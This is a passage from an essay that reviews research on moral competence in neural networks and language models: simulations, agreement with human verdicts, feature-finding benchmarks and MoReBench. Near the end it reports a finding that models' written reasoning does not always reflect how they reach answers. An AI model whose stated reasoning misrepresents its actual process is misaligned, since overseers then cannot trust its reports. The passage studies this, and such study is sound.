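of the two agents alive, compared with 1 if the passer-by does nothing. At a level of +0.5, the chance is 25 percent, and an attempt leaves only 0.5 alive. Attempts save lives on balance when the level is below 0, and an agent with a courage of exactly 0 makes those attempts and no others. An agent with a courage of +1 attempts every rescue and leaves on average 1 of the two alive, so in the long run its recklessness saves no more lives than cowardice would.

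The agents started with random values and adjusted them according to what their training rewarded. In some runs they could also copy the values of a more successful agent with the same goals. Stenseke ran each version ten times for 1,000 days and replaced the agents that died:

| What the training rewarded | Death rate | Death rate with copying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no learning) | 2.45 | – |
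| Selfish acts | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Earning praise and avoiding blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| A mixture of selfish and selfless acts | 1.84 | 1.80 |

The rate is the number of deaths per day divided by five, so 3.04 means about 15 deaths a day. Agents that learned from praise and blame did only slightly better than agents that learned nothing, partly because praise encouraged them to be reckless and to give away food they needed. Copying made the selfish agents worse because the agents they copied were the most successful at being selfish. The Dreyfuses' learner runs the same risk because she takes her standard from the accepted experts.

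The simulation shows that feedback can shape conduct as well as labels, but it is a very easy case. Each virtue is a single threshold, and Stenseke decided in advance which virtue applied in each situation. No agent had to notice that a cry from the water calls for courage, and courage never conflicted with generosity. On McDowell's view, the agents therefore did not have to do most of what virtue involves. Stenseke also warns that a low death rate does not measure other values, such as justice and respect.

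### Agreement with human verdicts

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi, an early large-scale attempt to teach a language model moral verdicts, on a large collection of people's judgments about everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues accept that Delphi models common moral intuitions well, but they deny that this amounts to competence. They compare it with a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions, which would reproduce common mistakes such as the belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller.

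Another criticism is that a model trained on many people's verdicts learns to give the majority's. That verdict matches nearly everyone's when 95 people in 100 think an act is wrong, but when only 55 do, it contradicts the other 45 and hides the disagreement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) compared later language models' verdicts on real dilemmas with people's. The models matched people where people largely agreed, but did not capture the range of opinion where people were divided. They also relied on a narrower set of values than people did. Prompting the models to consider a wider range of values substantially reduced the gap, so part of it came from the original prompts.

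Correlation can also overstate how closely a model agrees with people. Suppose people rate three acts 1, 2 and 3 for wrongness, and a model rates them 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is perfect, although the model is two points harsher than people every time. Grizzard and colleagues found in 2025 that ChatGPT's ratings can correlate highly with human ones and still show large, stable biases, according to Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026).

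Studies of rewording give the critics better evidence. According to Kilov and colleagues, Albrecht and colleagues examined language models in 2022 that had scored above the human level on sets of ethical questions. The models also made basic moral errors that people rarely make, and the experimenters could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content. Like Network B, which detected an audience instead of cruelty, these models had apparently learned cues that worked on the test cases but had nothing to do with right and wrong.

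More recent models still have this problem to some extent. Zhu and Lazar report that when Shaw and colleagues (2026) placed short, irrelevant emotional stories next to moral cases, the stories could shift models' judgments by more than 30 percent, even in cases with little ambiguity. Irrelevant details influence people too, but Cheung and colleagues (2025), whom Zhu and Lazar also cite, found that models' moral decisions showed stronger versions of human cognitive biases. These results show that a model's moral judgment is unreliable, but they don't show that it has none, just as a judge's bad temper before lunch doesn't show that she is ignorant of the law.

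### Finding what matters

Most of these tests make the task easier by describing only what is relevant. When a case begins "Sam stole", the model doesn't have to work out what matters. To see what happens without this help, Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments in 2025 on six models released in 2024 or early 2025.

The models and members of the public answered the same questions about short moral cases. They had to list the morally relevant features, say how much each one mattered and why, reach an overall judgment, and say what else they would need to know. Raters compared two answers at a time and chose the better one on each point. The first experiment used 12 published cases and 590 raters. The second used 12 new cases and 586 other raters. In the new cases, the researchers avoided morally loaded words and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details.

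They reported each model's results as a coefficient b, with the human answers set at 0. The coefficient gives the model's expected chance of beating a human answer:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^−b)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a coefficient of −0.35 for finding relevant features in the new cases, so its chance of winning was about 41 percent. The other results for the same task, converted in the same way, were:

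| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at judging how much each feature mattered in the new cases, but no model did clearly worse at connecting features with reasons or at reaching an overall conclusion. Some of these models therefore seemed to have more trouble noticing what mattered than reasoning about it. Critics of connectionism would expect nearly the opposite, since they usually grant that networks can detect patterns but deny that they can reason.

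The models may have done better on the published cases because they had seen them in training. The new cases also differed in wording and in the amount of irrelevant detail, so the experiments do not show whether novelty or one of these other differences caused the decline. Raters may also have preferred a certain style of writing. The researchers had chosen the best of several human answers for each case, so the models' wins and losses both reflect better on them than they would against typical human answers. Professional philosophers took part in the second experiment and did no better than the selected members of the public, so philosophical training did not seem to help people give the answers raters preferred.

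Some of the same researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion in a newer study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They tested eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 short cases that GPT-5.4 had written. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, then did so again after the researchers had added noise. The noise was an unrelated conversation, a set of irrelevant details, or one of the short stories that Shaw and colleagues had used.

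To compare the lists, the researchers used a separate network to turn each feature into a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where statements with similar meanings lie close together. They matched each feature with the most similar one on the other list and averaged the similarities, with 1 as the highest possible score. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. Lists for the same case with and without noise averaged from 0.80 for Nemotron 3 Super to 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. Lists from Qwen2.5 0.5B, a much smaller and older model, sometimes scored no higher than lists for unrelated cases would, so the measure can detect failure.

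Kilov and colleagues point out that a model giving the same generic answer to everything would look perfectly stable. That can't be the whole explanation, because such a model's answers to unrelated cases would be just as similar. A better alternative is that two lists about the same case resemble each other partly because they mention the same people and events, whether or not those matter morally. An average can also hide mistakes. If five features match at 0.86 and a sixth, taken from the noise, matches nothing better than 0.5, the average is

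(5 × 0.86 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.80

A model could therefore treat one irrelevant detail in six as morally relevant and still get the lowest score any of the eight received. The noise often changed how many features the models listed. Kilov and colleagues think it mostly affected how finely the models divided up the same content, but they acknowledge they can't rule out real moral changes.

The two studies are compatible, because the earlier one compared models with people and the later one compared newer models with themselves. Together they suggest that recent models track roughly the same moral content when a case is cluttered, but they do not establish that these models find what a perceptive person would.

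Neither study tested the kind of perception that the dinner guest used, because someone had already put every situation into words. Whoever mentions a fixed smile in a description has already picked it out from everything else in the room. Zhu and Lazar cite a study of this harder task by Rezaei and colleagues (2025), who showed models videos filmed from a participant's point of view and asked about the norms that applied. The best models then available did far worse than people. They may have failed to make out what was happening in the videos rather than what mattered about it, but either failure would make a dinner guest miss the humiliation.

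### The quality of moral reasoning

Many moral cases have no agreed verdict, so a test that uses them can examine only how a model reasons. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy to write criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappetising meal to show that she cares, and the user asks whether to force it down. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, weighted by importance, and some describe mistakes to avoid. Another language model judged which criteria each answer met.

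The researchers applied the criteria mainly to the reasoning that models write before they answer. Averaged over 14 models available in 2025, the results were:

| What the criteria concerned | Share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Giving helpful guidance | 50.1% |
| Weighing considerations against one another | 47.9% |

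Qwen3-235B scored highest on weighing considerations, at 65.1 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest, at 26.9 percent. Scores on the benchmark were almost uncorrelated with scores in mathematics or programming. In one case about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that students who rely on a tutor might stop thinking for themselves and then play worse in tournaments.

The models did worst at the part that looks most like reasoning, which seems to support the critics. But the makers of several models, including the Gemini and GPT families, release only summaries of the models' reasoning, so a low score might mean that a summary left something out. Longer reasoning also has more chances to satisfy a criterion, which may explain why small models often beat larger ones from the same company. The high score for avoiding harm is partly an effect of the scoring, since a model can avoid recommending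 anything harmful by making no recommendation.

The human experts also fell well short of full marks. Some of them wrote about 500 words of what they considered high-quality reasoning, which scored an average of 0.53 out of 1. A second group, who argued for the opposite conclusions, scored 0.55. The similar scores indicate that the test did not favour one side of a dilemma. The experts' low scores also mean that a model can fall well short of a perfect score without reasoning worse than an expert.

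Zhu and Lazar reanalysed the benchmark in 2026, using newer models, and reached a much more favourable conclusion. They first gave the models the experts' own task, which was to write a checklist for judging answers to a dilemma. They then measured how much of the experts' checklist each model had covered, and compared this with the score of the same model's ordinary answers on 100 dilemmas:

| Model | Experts' points covered by its checklist | Score of its own answers |
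|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 85.7 | 54.1 |

The models can evidently list considerations that they leave out of their own answers. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence of knowledge that the original test did not bring out. But Ryle would have pointed out that someone can recite what a good answer should contain and still not know how to give one. The gap between what the models list and what they include in their answers is widest for the small models, which can list nearly as many of the experts' points as the large ones but make less use of them. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because a checklist only had to express the same underlying point as the experts' criterion, while an answer had to satisfy the criterion as written.

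The models' checklists also contained considerations the experts had missed. On 100 dilemmas, the points found only in the models' lists outnumbered those found only in the experts' by more than two to one. Humiliation or shame, which the dinner guest noticed, appeared 47 times among the models' extra points and 4 times among the experts'. But many of the extra points concerned how to present an answer, such as giving a balanced account of the dilemma. GPT-5.4 also helped decide which points counted as extra, and its own checklists came out best, which may reflect a bias toward its own wording.

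Zhu and Lazar then argued that the experts had made many criteria too specific. The experts had been told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but some criteria combined several demands or required a particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 flagged 44 percent of the criteria and proposed new versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro checked. With the new criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. GPT-5.4 went from 70.2 to 89.9, Claude Opus 4.6 from 73.0 to 90.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 71.6 to 88.9.

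This shows that the original scores depended heavily on wording, so *MoReBench* is weaker evidence against the models than it first appeared. The higher scores are less clearly evidence for them. The score of Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, rose to 89.0, almost level with GPT-5.4. Of the rewritten criteria that described something desirable, 83 percent were satisfied by both Gemma and another small model. Either small models reason about dilemmas almost as well as the largest ones, or the new criteria no longer separate good reasoning from adequate reasoning. Scoring the experts' deliberately poor answers with the new criteria would help show which is true, because those answers should still get low scores if the criteria are useful.

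Using human judges does not remove the difficulty. Zhu and Lazar cite Dillion and colleagues (2025), who found that people can rate a language model's moral expertise as highly as an expert ethicist's. The raters may be responding to good reasoning, or to confident and well-organised prose, which language models produce easily. Haas and colleagues' facsimile problem applies here because imitation could also produce anything that persuades a reader.

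These studies are nevertheless strong evidence against the view that moral cases are too complex for a network. Current models can name most of the considerations that philosophers think relevant to a difficult dilemma, including many that depend on its details. The studies are weaker evidence against the objection that networks do not reason, because a good written argument is evidence of reasoning only if the conclusion depends on it.

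### Do the stated reasons drive the verdict?

Chiu and colleagues compared the quality of each model's preliminary reasoning with that of its final answer. When they adjusted the scores for length, models with better reasoning tended to give better answers, with a correlation of 0.47. With so few models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. Without the adjustment, the correlation was 0.21, which could easily arise by chance.

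Even a perfect correlation would not show whether models use the reasoning they write. In work outside ethics, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, concluded that models' written reasoning does not always reflect how they reach their answers (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025).

There is also some indirect evidence about moral cases. Shaw and colleagues found that irrelevant emotional stories could change models' verdicts. When Kilov and colleagues added stories from the same set in 2026, their models still listed much the same relevant features. If both results hold for a single model, its verdict can change while the considerations it lists stay much the same. Something else must then be affecting the verdict, perhaps by changing how much weight the model gives those considerations.

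This would resemble what Haidt believes about people. But the two groups of researchers did not test the same models in the same way, and asking a model to list features may itself keep it focused on them. Researchers could test this directly by asking one model for its reasons and its verdict together, with and without the story. They could then delete one of the stated reasons and see whether this changed the verdict more than the story had.
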